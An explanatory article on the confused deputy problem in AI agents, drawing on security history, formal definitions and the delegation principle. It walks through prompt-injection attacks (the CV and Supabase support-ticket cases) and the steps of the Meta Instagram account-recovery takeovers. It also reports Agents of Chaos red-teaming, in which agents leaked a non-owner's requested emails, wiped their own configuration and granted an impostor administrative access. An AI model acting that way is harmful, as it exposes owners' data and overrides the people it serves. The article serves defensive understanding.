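# The confused deputy problem in AI agents that hold more privilege than their users

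## What a confused deputy is

A confused deputy is a program that acts on requests from others and uses its own authority where it should have used only the requester's. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler that wiped out a company's billing records because a customer had named the billing file as the output file. AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, can have the same fault. An organisation can give an agent wider access than its users have, and a user may then obtain through the agent what the organisation would refuse them directly.

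For example, a company's AI agent might be able to read the salary records of all 400 employees. Dana, an employee, may read only her own, and Lee, a manager, may read nine. If Dana asks the agent for everyone's salary, whether she gets the list depends on whose permissions the system checks, hers or the agent's.

### Principals, permissions and authority

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and therefore the unit of accountability. A person, a program or an agent can be a principal, so Dana, Lee and the assistant all qualify. A permission is a principal's recorded right to perform one kind of action on one resource. Reading and writing need separate permissions. Dana, for example, is allowed to read her salary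 record but not to change it.

Many systems record permissions in access control lists. Each resource has a list of which principals may do what to it. When a request comes in, the system identifies the principal making it, looks for that principal on the resource's list, and allows or refuses the action. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) combines these lists into a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. In the salary example, Dana's row has one filled cell, Lee's has nine and the assistant's has 400.

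Authority is broader than permission. It covers everything a principal can bring about, directly or through others that act for it. If the assistant fetches any record Dana asks for, her authority extends to all 400 records, although she is on the access control list for only one. An administrator who audits the lists will find nothing wrong with them.

Designation means saying which resource an action should affect, for example by giving a file name. Ambient authority applies to every action a program takes, without the program choosing it. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a Unix program opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A person in that world never has to say on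 whose behalf they want to go in.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy calls his story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran it by typing a command, and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find errors.

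Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language customers used, so they made the compiler collect statistics and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler needed permission to write in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

SYSX also held BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, and the check passed because the compiler had its licence and BILL was in its home directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

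No component malfunctioned. The operating system correctly determined that the compiler had permission to write to BILL, but nothing checked whether the customer had that permission. Hardy does not record the customer's motive, and the outcome would have been the same for a saboteur as for someone who was merely curious.

Hardy considers three checks that could be added to the compiler and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse any file name that points to another directory, but customers have good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the staff would have had to revise the compiler whenever they added another. All three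 checks make the compiler guess what the customer may do from a file name, which does not contain that information.

The fault is hard to catch because of when it arose. The compiler's code for writing output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and by Hardy's account it became wrong, without being changed, when the staff gave the compiler its licence. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then the right remedy would not have been clear.

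Changing the operating system's general rules for opening files also caused problems. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke programs that legitimately needed access. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

A narrower licence, with permission to write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, would have saved BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT as the destination and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds readers who look for other solutions that STAT needs protection as well. In Miller and colleagues' simplified version of the story, the compiler has write access to BILL itself, in order to store billing data, and a customer who names BILL still overwrites it. Narrower permissions limit the damage, but the fault remains for every file that the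 deputy can write to and the requester cannot.

Tymshare's actual repair was a new system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) to "switch hats", which let the compiler select which of its two authorities to use. It could open STAT under its own licence and the debugging file under the customer's permissions, so a request for BILL would properly fail. This dealt with the cause and was enough for the compiler. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the call did not cover the authority that the system granted over things other than files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise it, and the changes spread across the system.

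Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". The customer lends it authority by running it, and Tymshare gives it authority through the licence. The compiler is meant to use the licence when it writes statistics and the customer's authority when it writes debugging output. "The compiler had no way of expressing these intents!" Hardy writes. Its request to the operating system included a file name but didn't specify which authority to use, so the operating system allowed the request if either authority was sufficient.

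Miller and colleagues attribute the problem to the separation of designation from permission. The customer designated BILL, Tymshare's licence permitted the compiler to write to it, and the two were first combined in the compiler's request. Hardy's solution was to join them in a capability, an unforgeable reference that both designates a file and permits its use. A customer without access to BILL would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

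### The AI agent as deputy

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act autonomously, with limited human supervision, to achieve complex goals. In the agents this report covers, a large language model makes the decisions. The model takes in and produces text, and it needs tool calls to take actions such as opening a database.

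OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes tool use in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call naming a tool and its arguments, such as a weather tool and "Paris". The application runs the code for that tool, then sends the result back to the model. The model then writes its answer or proposes another call. The runtime is the software around the model that assembles its input and executes its tool calls. An agent's power to act therefore lies in the runtime and in the credentials it holds, which are the keys or tokens that identify the agent to other systems.

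The operator is the organisation or developer that deploys an agent and sets its tools and credentials. The user is the person who makes requests of the deployed agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also distinguishes operators from users, though it uses "principals" for the parties its models should help, including Anthropic itself. An operator and a user may have quite different rights. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that an operator may expose tools that a given user is not authorised to use.

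Dana asks the assistant to show her all salaries. The runtime sends her message to the model, along with a list of tools that includes one for reading salary records. The model proposes a call to that tool, with "all employees" as the argument, and the runtime executes it with the assistant's credential. The database finds the assistant on the access control list of every record and returns all 400, which the model puts in a table for Dana. Like Tymshare's operating system, the database checks only the deputy's permissions.

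Unlike Tymshare's customer, who had to learn the name BILL, Dana doesn't need to know what the salary database is called or even that it exists, because the model turns an ordinary sentence into a tool and an argument. Surapani and colleagues point out that planning steps, retrieved documents and arguments written by the model can all come between a user's request and the resulting action. After a few such steps, it may be hard to tell whose request a tool call serves.

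Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition formally. Let $R$ be the set of all permissions, written as pairs, so that $(a, b) \in R$ means that $a$ may access $b$. An agent working on a user's task is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource $s_{target}$ for which

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

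An agent is a confused deputy when it fulfills a user's request with a permission the user lacks. One example is a user who types "show me all employee salaries" to an agent with access to the personnel database. When Dana makes this request, she lacks permission to see 399 of the 400 records, all but her own. If Lee made the same request, Lee would lack permission to see 391.

The condition assumes that the system knows who the user is, and Dana has logged in properly as herself. Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of "source authorization", their requirement that an agent follow instructions only from authorised sources. The label fits loosely, because their formal version of the requirement tests whether the source of an instruction is authenticated. Dana would pass that test, and the problem is that she lacks an entry in $R$.

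Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a very similar definition and explicitly requires that the deputy perform the action as a consequence of the user's request. This excludes some innocent cases. Suppose the assistant reads all 400 records every night to prepare the payroll, and Dana happens to be chatting with it at the time. She lacks the permission the assistant is using, but her request did not cause it to read the records, so nobody has gained anything through the deputy.

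The case is harder if Dana asks for the company's average salary. The assistant must read 399 records that she is not allowed to see, so the formal condition holds, but she receives only a single number that the company might be happy to publish. Some services rightly do what their users cannot, and the two-line formula does not distinguish them from confused deputies. That distinction depends on the judgement that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions, which Siu and colleagues state in prose but leave out of the formula. Booth and colleagues treated the matter as open in February 2026, when they asked the public how to determine whether users are authorised to see what an agent has aggregated.

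### Direct requests and injected requests

A request that exceeds the user's permissions can reach an agent in two ways. The user can make it directly, as Dana does, or a third party can write it into material that the agent reads. The second is prompt injection if the agent wrongly follows the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model complies. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far and have no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

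Some instructions in documents are legitimate. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to act on the line about the oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore count a case as injection only when the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. They also describe "direct prompt injection", in which a logged-in user tells the agent to disregard the operator's instructions. Dana's request is not direct prompt injection, because she asks a plain question and doesn't try to override anything.

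The two routes call for different defences. Suppose Lee asks the assistant to summarise an applicant's CV, and a hidden line in the CV tells the assistant to email the salary records to an outside address. If the assistant works with its own permissions, 400 records can leave the company. If the system limits it to Lee's permissions, the nine records Lee may read can still leave. Limiting the assistant to Dana's permissions would stop her direct request completely, because it could then read only her own record.

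Authors differ on which of these cases count as confused deputies. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, defines a confused deputy only as an agent that an attacker manipulates through injected content. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as one variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SudoBench*, a test of language models by some of the researchers behind the formal condition, reserve the term for cases where a verified user asks for something the session does not permit, and they count requests inside documents separately as injection. Their usage is closest to the original. Tymshare's customer injected nothing and only typed a file name where the compiler accepted one, so a definition that requires injected content would exclude the case that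 gave the problem its name.

The main subject here is the direct request, which requires no injection, hidden text or stolen password. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in every document would still be vulnerable to it. Dana need not mean any harm. She may not know that she isn't allowed to see the salaries, and if the assistant answers, she has no reason to suspect that they are off limits.

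## Where an agent's extra access comes from, and cases of its misuse

If the assistant gives Dana salary records that she is not allowed to read, her identity was lost somewhere between her message and the database. The security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant, FailMed AI, to demonstrate the confused deputy problem, and published code that makes it easy to see where the user's identity is lost.

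### The path of a request

A patient called John Doe logs in, and the application stores his patient number, 1, in his session (its record of who is logged in). He then asks about patient 2. The application adds his message to the model's context, all the text the model receives at once. The context also holds a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the description of a tool that retrieves medical histories. The model proposes calling that tool with the argument "2". The application runs the tool's code, which fetches patient 2's record from the database, and the model shows the record to John Doe.

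His identity is lost when the runtime, here the application, executes the proposed call. Until then, the session identifies him, but the call contains only a tool name and a patient number, and the tool's code never reads the session. It opens the database with the application's own access, so the database receives a valid query from a program that may read every record. Dana's identity is lost at the same point.

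*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, reports that a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the user's consent or to the principals on whose behalf the agent makes it. This also makes later investigation harder, because each tool keeps its own log and nothing connects the entries to the request that caused them. The survey also identifies a weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools through a server. An agent that has authenticated to an MCP server can use every tool on it, and the tools share the server's privileges. A harmless-looking request to one tool can therefore trigger an action that needs much higher privileges.

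An operator could try telling the model who the user is and what that user may see. Quarkslab added a sentence to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and John Doe's direct request then failed. But when Quarkslab gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment asking for everything on patient 2, the assistant disclosed the record again. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, so the trial doesn't show how often current models would fail. In December 2025, Tenable, another security company, gave a travel-booking agent restrictive instructions and still extracted sensitive data by prompt injection.

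A check in the tool's code stopped the leak in FailMed AI by comparing the requested patient number with the one in the session. Quarkslab also shows a shorter fix, in which the tool takes no patient number and always uses the session's. With that change, even the original, weak system prompt is safe against this request, because the model's output no longer affects whose record the tool fetches.

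### Whose credential the agent carries

The missing identity matters more because the stored credential often grants broad access. Operators usually have an understandable reason for allowing this.

Many agents use a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person and serves all the agent's users. Its permissions have to cover every task the agent performs for anyone. Because the salary assistant also prepares the payroll, its account can read every record even when Dana is using it. With a service account, the operator manages one credential instead of hundreds, users don't need their own database accounts, and the agent can work at night when nobody is logged in.

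In a blog post on ten configuration mistakes it finds in real organisations, Microsoft (2026) gives the invented example of a help-desk agent connected to a company database. The builder switches off the login, reasoning that only colleagues will use the agent and that the data belongs to employees anyway. As a result, the runtime never receives the user's identity. Microsoft writes that agents like this turn up surprisingly often and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one, but it gives no counts.

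An agent can also run on the personal credentials of whoever built it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming, allows this for individual tools. Everyone who uses such an agent gets the builder's permissions for the tool. If a personnel officer with access to all salaries had built the assistant this way, Dana's question would reach the database as the officer's own query. Microsoft warns administrators in its documentation that users may retrieve information or take actions that only the builder's account allows.

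Builders often choose the setting for convenience while testing and then publish the agent without changing it. Others choose it deliberately. Duffy (2026), a builder who asked for help on Microsoft's support forum in January, had connected an agent to ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests. He wanted the agent to use his own read-only access because his teammates had no ServiceNow connection and would never get one. Copilot Studio had warned him that publishing the agent would allow this use of his credentials, and he had agreed. But a teammate may lack access because nobody bought a licence or because they aren't supposed to see the data, and an agent using Duffy's credentials gives the same answer in both cases.

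Administrators can forbid builders' credentials, but every tool call then needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working. In separate guidance, Microsoft recommends the builder's credentials only for low-risk uses or where access is implicit, such as looking up a support phone number by postcode. For data that only some users may see, it recommends the user's own login.

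It is unclear how many agents run on their builder's credentials, and sources disagree about whether this is the default in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft wrote in a February 2026 post that the product's tools use the end user's credentials by default and that a builder who changes this gets a warning. In June, Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, said in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that the builder's credentials are the default, so a junior employee can reach a far more privileged agent by opening a chat in Teams. Microsoft partly supports him by acknowledging in its post that builder authentication is the default for certain tools. Neither source names an organisation that lost data this way, and although the pattern is well documented, public cases of harm from it are not.

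### An administrator's key

Developers who connect a coding agent to a database often give it an administrator's key, because they want it to inspect and change whatever the work requires. A 2025 demonstration involving database software from the company Supabase showed the risk. The software can apply "row-level security", rules about which rows of a table each account may read, but its `service_role` key is exempt from those rules.

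The security firm General Analysis described the following attack in a report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in July 2025. A customer files a support ticket containing instructions for the developer's coding agent to read a table called `integration_tokens`, which holds credentials for other services, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Later, the developer asks the agent to list recent tickets. The agent reads the customer's instructions and may follow them, which it can do because its key gives it access to the table. If it does, the customer can read the credentials in the ticket.

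Supabase's response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), disputes part of this account. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data through such a connection, and it objected to the claim that the agent bypasses row-level security, which it said remains fully enforced. But it acknowledged that the agent in the demonstration had operated at a higher privilege. These positions are compatible because row-level security rules still restrict ordinary accounts, but they gave no protection against an agent whose key was exempt from them.

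Limiting this agent to its user's permissions would not have helped, because the developer using it was entitled to read the table. The case therefore meets the formal condition for a confused deputy only if the requester is the customer, whose text caused the action, rather than the developer. A key that gave access only to the tickets would have kept the agent from reading the credentials, whoever wrote the instructions.

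Supabase had tried to make the model less likely to obey commands in query results. It wrapped the results in warnings against doing so, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing credentials into the ticket, the final step of the attack, but Supabase still considers injection the main concern in that mode because the agent can reveal what it reads. The company advises keeping agents away from live data altogether, but admits that many people who build software alone with AI tools have no separate test database and work directly on the live one.

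### How a language model differs from Hardy's compiler

The programmers of Hardy's compiler had fixed what it did, so the customer could choose only which file it wrote to. A language model chooses both the action and its target. Given a tool that runs database queries, it can read, copy or delete data in any order. A reviewer could in principle have listed the places where the compiler wrote to a file, but the same list for an agent would have to include everything its tools and credentials permit.

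The compiler also received the customer's file name in a fixed position on the command line, so its programmers could tell which text came from the customer. A model receives everything in its context as one run of text, so someone who never opened a chat with the agent can still make requests of it, like the customer who filed the support ticket. Surapani and colleagues count this among the ways agents differ from the operating-system case, where the hostile request was an explicit call. They also count the fact that the authority behind an agent's action is spread across people, operators, runtimes and services, and sometimes further agents that pass requests along.

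The compiler would have overwritten BILL for any customer who typed the name, so one test with that name would have exposed the fault. A model's choice depends on the wording of everything in its context and partly on chance, so an agent that refuses a request in testing may grant it later. Unlike the compiler, though, a model may notice that a request looks improper and decline it. SudoBench measures how often models do so when a known user lacks permission. In the cases that follow, agents declined some requests and granted others that were just as improper.

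### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could answer questions and carry out requests, such as resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). Meta advertised help at any hour and replies that typically took less than five seconds. It also began offering the assistant to people locked out of their accounts, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Recovery through Instagram's automated ticketing system could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

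Attackers found that the assistant would also help them into other people's accounts. Krebs describes a video of the method that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker uses a VPN to appear to be near the victim's home town, requests a password reset and chooses to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asks it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends that address a one-time code, which the attacker can use to reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes one video's request, which begins "Just link my new email address" and then gives the target's username and the attacker's address.

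The attackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also targeted very short usernames, which can sell for high prices. They told their followers that the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, Meta wrote that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug "in a separate code path" meant the system did not check whether the email address supplied by the requester matched the one on the account. The system sent a reset link to the new address instead of rejecting the request. The letter mentions a link where the video shows a code, but in both versions the system accepted a stranger's address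 as if the account's owner had registered it.

Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the company's filing in Maine said that the attacks began around 17 April, more than six weeks earlier, and affected 20,225 people. In its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska count of 37 an upper bound, though some reports treated the 20,225 figure as a minimum. The company counted accounts that had no second login factor, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and which an outsider had probably entered. The rightful owners may have made some of those resets.

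The attackers' wording supports Meta's explanation that a bug was to blame and not its AI, although Meta has an obvious interest in saying so. An honest user who had lost access to an old mailbox would have typed much the same message. Because nothing in the conversation distinguished the owner from the thief, a more capable model would have had little evidence to use. The system could have compared the supplied address with the registered one in a line of code. Willison (2026) remarked that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, since the attackers had simply asked. He blamed the decision to connect a chatbot to a recovery process that it could complete in one step.

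Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* agrees that a better model would have handed over the same accounts, but adds that a human support worker would have stopped the attack. On this view, companies had long relied on their staff's judgement for checks that nobody wrote into software, and lost those checks when the agent replaced the staff. That may well be true of the White House account, where a stranger's request should have looked odd, but it is less convincing for thousands of ordinary accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher whom Krebs interviewed, points out that attackers also talk human support workers into giving them access. Meta also says that the check was part of the design but was faulty.

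Stack Overflow's sample code adds an address only if the requester has logged in as the account's owner, which doesn't work for a recovery tool because people use one when they cannot log in. Meta's planned fix instead compares the address with the account's existing information before any reset, so users can prove ownership by opening the registered mailbox. Users who have also lost access to that mailbox will need some other proof, which the model cannot get from its impression of them in a chat.

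The Meta case doesn't fit neatly with the formal definition of a confused deputy, in which the system has already authenticated the user, because Meta's system had not established who the attackers were. It still fits Hardy's description well. The recovery system had authority over every account and used it for a requester who had not shown a right to any of them.

### Assistants that strangers can write to

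A personal assistant agent works for one owner and has access to that owner's mail, files and accounts. It may have no more authority than its owner, but it has far more than the other people who send it messages, and dealing with those people is much of its purpose. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what such people could obtain from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. When installed on a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on that computer.

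The researchers kept their agents on separate virtual machines, away from personal computers. Each agent had an owner, storage that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to the chat platform Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. Four of the agents, including Ash and Jarvis, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

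The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of what a researcher who did not own them asked for. They listed directories, created and transferred files, and disclosed file contents, although many of the requests had no evident purpose and did nothing for the agents' owner. In general, the agents did what anyone asked if it did not look harmful. When an outsider wanted to arrange a meeting with Doug's owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

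The largest disclosure came from Ash. A researcher named Aditya, who was not its owner, complained about lost emails, rejected each solution Ash suggested and accused it of breaching his privacy. Ash apologised. Aditya then said time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the day before, claiming it would be quicker to filter the list himself. Ash returned 124 records with senders, subjects and message numbers, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the messages, it sent him nine emails, all unrelated to him.

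The researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of Jarvis's fictional owner. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the whole email, it passed on the message with the number still in it. The requester had no more right to read the owner's mail the second time, so the refusal evidently depended on how sensitive the request sounded.

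Outsiders could use the agents' access to take actions as well as to read data. One asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and after repeated requests it reset its whole email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another outsider told Ash and a second agent to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days at their owners' expense.

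One attack exploited the way the agents recognised their owner. A researcher changed a Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to treat the researcher as its owner. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files on command and gave the researcher administrative access. Discord attached a reliable identifier to every message, but the setup relied on the model to compare it with the owner's. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would give the model an ID to check against but would still rely on the model to check it.

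The agents also refused many requests. One would not send an email with a forged sender address, even when the researcher presented it as a harmless technical challenge. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly on the server, though it had the technical means. Another agent rejected more than fourteen variations on fake administrator tags and decoded a disguised message well enough to recognise it as an attempt to steal data. Doug and Mira both dismissed an email whose author claimed to be their real owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to dismiss it, but their check was unreliable because they asked the Discord account that the email described as stolen.

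Most of the refused requests resembled familiar attacks, while the successful ones tended to look like office work. Judging requests by their appearance is a poor substitute for a permission check, because a request to list some emails looks the same whether or not the person asking is allowed to read them.

*Agents of Chaos* gives no failure rates. The researchers set out to find single examples of failure, recorded only some of their unsuccessful attempts, and had removed restrictions that a cautious operator would keep. The paper does show that agents can respond differently to the same request. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, which had the same owner and underlying model, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their earlier conversations differed, so the difference may not be due to chance alone. When the two agents later discussed the request on Discord, Doug called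 it social engineering, and Mira asked their owner whether it should be more like Doug.

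## The rule that authority cannot be delegated beyond what the delegator holds

Nobody can delegate more authority than they hold. If Dana is allowed to read only one salary record, she can authorise the assistant to read only that record for her, even if its own privileges let it read more. The rule distinguishes what a deputy is allowed to do for a requester from what it is able to do. Lawyers had a version of this rule long before computers existed.

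### Two maxims from the law

The Roman jurist Ulpianus wrote in *Digest L, 17, 54*: "No one can transfer to another a right which he himself does not possess." The Latin is a little broader, since *nemo plus iuris* means "no one … more right". It also covers people who hold a limited right and try to pass on a fuller one, as Lee would by giving someone permission to change a salary that Lee may only read. According to Longchamps de Bérier (2014), in *Z uwag do metodologii nauki prawa prywatnego*, Ulpianus was writing about inheritance in the early third century, and the emperor Justinian's compilers made the sentence a universal rule in the sixth.

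Lawmakers can make exceptions to the maxim, although some legal scholars admire it as logical and infallible, as Rodríguez Diez (2015) reports in *Origen y evolución de la regla "nemo plus iuris"*. Many legal systems, for example, protect certain buyers who paid in good faith for goods the seller did not own. In computers, too, the maxim holds only where designers have enforced it, because an operating system records whatever permissions its code allows someone to enter.

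A separate maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, holds that a delegate may not delegate further. Keyes (1987), in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law*, traces it to the thirteenth-century English jurist Bracton, who applied it to the king's judges and to attorneys. The reasoning was that people choose a delegate for personal qualities they trust, which someone else may not have. Permission to delegate overrides the maxim. Willis (1943), in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, calls it "at most a rule of construction", meaning a presumption about how to read a statute. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code lets an agent delegate when the act is purely mechanical, when only the sub-agent can lawfully perform it, when local custom allows it, or when the principal has specially authorised it.

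Ulpianus's maxim limits how much authority someone can pass on, while *delegatus* concerns whether a delegate may pass it on at all. Suppose Lee lets the assistant read nine salary records, and the assistant gives four of them to another agent that draws charts. This satisfies Ulpianus's maxim because the assistant shares less than it was given, but Lee may never have agreed to a second agent. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a proposal for authorising AI agents, lets a delegation include a separate limit, $K$, on the number of times it can be passed on. If $K = 0$, the agent must do the work itself.

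### Attenuation of privilege

Computer security adopted the rule as the principle of attenuation of privilege. UAH's *Access Control Matrix*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, states it as "A subject may not give rights it does not possess to another", where a subject is an active party such as a user or a running program. If $P_{giver}$ is the set of permissions the giver holds and $G$ is the set it passes on, the principle requires

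$$G \subseteq P_{giver}.$$

The principle limits only the authority that the delegator passes on, and the receiver may also hold permissions from elsewhere. The assistant's operator gave it access to 400 records, and Dana's request does not change that access.

Holding a permission does not always include the right to share it. In the UAH slides, a subject can pass on a right only if the right carries a copy flag, so Lee might be able to read nine records without being able to let Dana read them. According to the slides, systems usually do not apply attenuation to a resource's owner. An owner who lacks read access can grant it to herself, pass it on and then delete her own, so applying attenuation to owners would only add two steps.

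An older wording of the rule fits the confused deputy better. UC Davis' *Homework #1* (2012) attributes it to the computer scientist Peter Denning. Under his version, a procedure that receives an object as a parameter may do nothing to that object that its caller could not do. A parameter is something the caller supplies, such as a file name. The exercise asks students to compare this with the wording about granting rights. Only Denning's wording forbids what Hardy's compiler did. The customer who named BILL received no new permission, so nobody broke the rule about grants, but the customer passed BILL as a parameter and the compiler wrote to it when the customer could not.

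Likewise, Dana's recorded permissions do not change when the assistant shows her everyone's salary. A system that enforces attenuation only when someone edits recorded permissions therefore remains open to the confused deputy problem. It must also enforce attenuation whenever a deputy acts on something a requester designated.

### Why a longer chain cannot widen authority

Agents often pass work to other agents, and each handover is a chance for authority to grow. If every handover obeys the subset rule, it cannot. Let $P_0$ be the permissions of the person who starts the chain, and $P_n$ the permissions that have been passed along after $n$ handovers. The rule requires $P_{n+1} \subseteq P_n$ at every step. The claim is that $P_n \subseteq P_0$ for every $n$, and the proof is by induction:

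- For $n = 0$, the claim is $P_0 \subseteq P_0$, which is true of any set.
- If $P_n \subseteq P_0$ for some $n$, then $P_{n+1} \subseteq P_n \subseteq P_0$, so the claim also holds for $n + 1$.

A chain that starts with Lee's nine records might carry four after one handover and two after the next, but it can never carry a tenth. The proof fails if even one agent in the middle adds records from its own account to those it received, because $P_{n+1}$ is then no longer a subset of $P_n$, and everyone further down the chain may receive the extra records.

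Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove a fuller version that they call "Delegation cannot amplify". Their unit of authority is a grant, written $\gamma$, which covers one task. It contains a set $C$ of permitted effects, such as reading a record or disclosing it to a named person. It also contains obligations $O$ that someone must meet before anything is released, constraints $X$ on which sources may settle open details, and validity conditions $\Delta$ such as an expiry time. A grant $\gamma'$ is no wider than $\gamma$, written $\gamma' \preceq \gamma$, when

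$$C_{\gamma'} \subseteq C_{\gamma}, \quad O_{\gamma} \subseteq O_{\gamma'}, \quad X_{\gamma} \subseteq X_{\gamma'}, \quad \Delta_{\gamma'} \Rightarrow \Delta_{\gamma}.$$

The inclusions for $O$ and $X$ are reversed because additional obligations and constraints make a grant narrower. Suppose Lee's grant allows the assistant to read nine records until Friday, once the payroll office has approved. The assistant could pass on permission to read four of them until Thursday, subject to the same approval. It could not drop the approval requirement, even if it shortened the list of records.

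The theorem applies when each delegation, starting from a root grant $\gamma_0$, narrows the grant or leaves it unchanged, and a checkpoint verifies each credential and tests each action against the grant. Every later grant then satisfies $\gamma \preceq \gamma_0$, and no checkpoint permits an effect outside $C_{\gamma_0}$. The proof applies the same induction to all four parts of the grant.

Most of the practical work lies in satisfying the theorem's assumptions. Every action has to pass a checkpoint, since an agent with a second route to the database can ignore its grant. The checkpoint also needs an accurate description of what each action does. If a tool is described as returning one record but returns the whole table of 400, the checkpoint can approve a call that appears to be within the grant and still release every record. The relation "no wider than" must be well defined and transitive,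 so that if each grant is no wider than the one before it, the last is no wider than the first. Quantities need separate treatment because, as Wei and Xiong point out, two agents that may each make one purchase can make two in total without either exceeding its own limit. They prove the theorem but do not measure a deployed system.

The choice of root grant matters most for the confused deputy problem. The operator gave the assistant access to 400 records, so a chain that starts with the operator's grant can satisfy the theorem even if the assistant tells Dana everyone's salary. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a related result: in a suitably restricted environment, no skill (a third-party extension to an agent) can acquire authority beyond what follows from the capabilities it declares. This limit also depends on the starting point,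 because a skill that declares access to everything stays within it. For Dana's request, the root grant must include Dana's own limits. In Wei and Xiong's design, a grant service therefore considers the user's privileges, the task and the organisation's policy when it issues the first grant.

Access control in general offers no such easy guarantee. UC Davis' *Lecture 2, April 1* (2026) covers the question of whether a right can ever "leak", meaning that it appears in a cell of the permission table that did not contain it at the start. No algorithm can answer this for every system. The proof builds a permission table that simulates an arbitrary computer program, so that the right leaks exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. With attenuation, the form of each step guarantees an upper limit on the authority a delegation chain can pass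 on, so there is no need to search possible sequences of commands for one.

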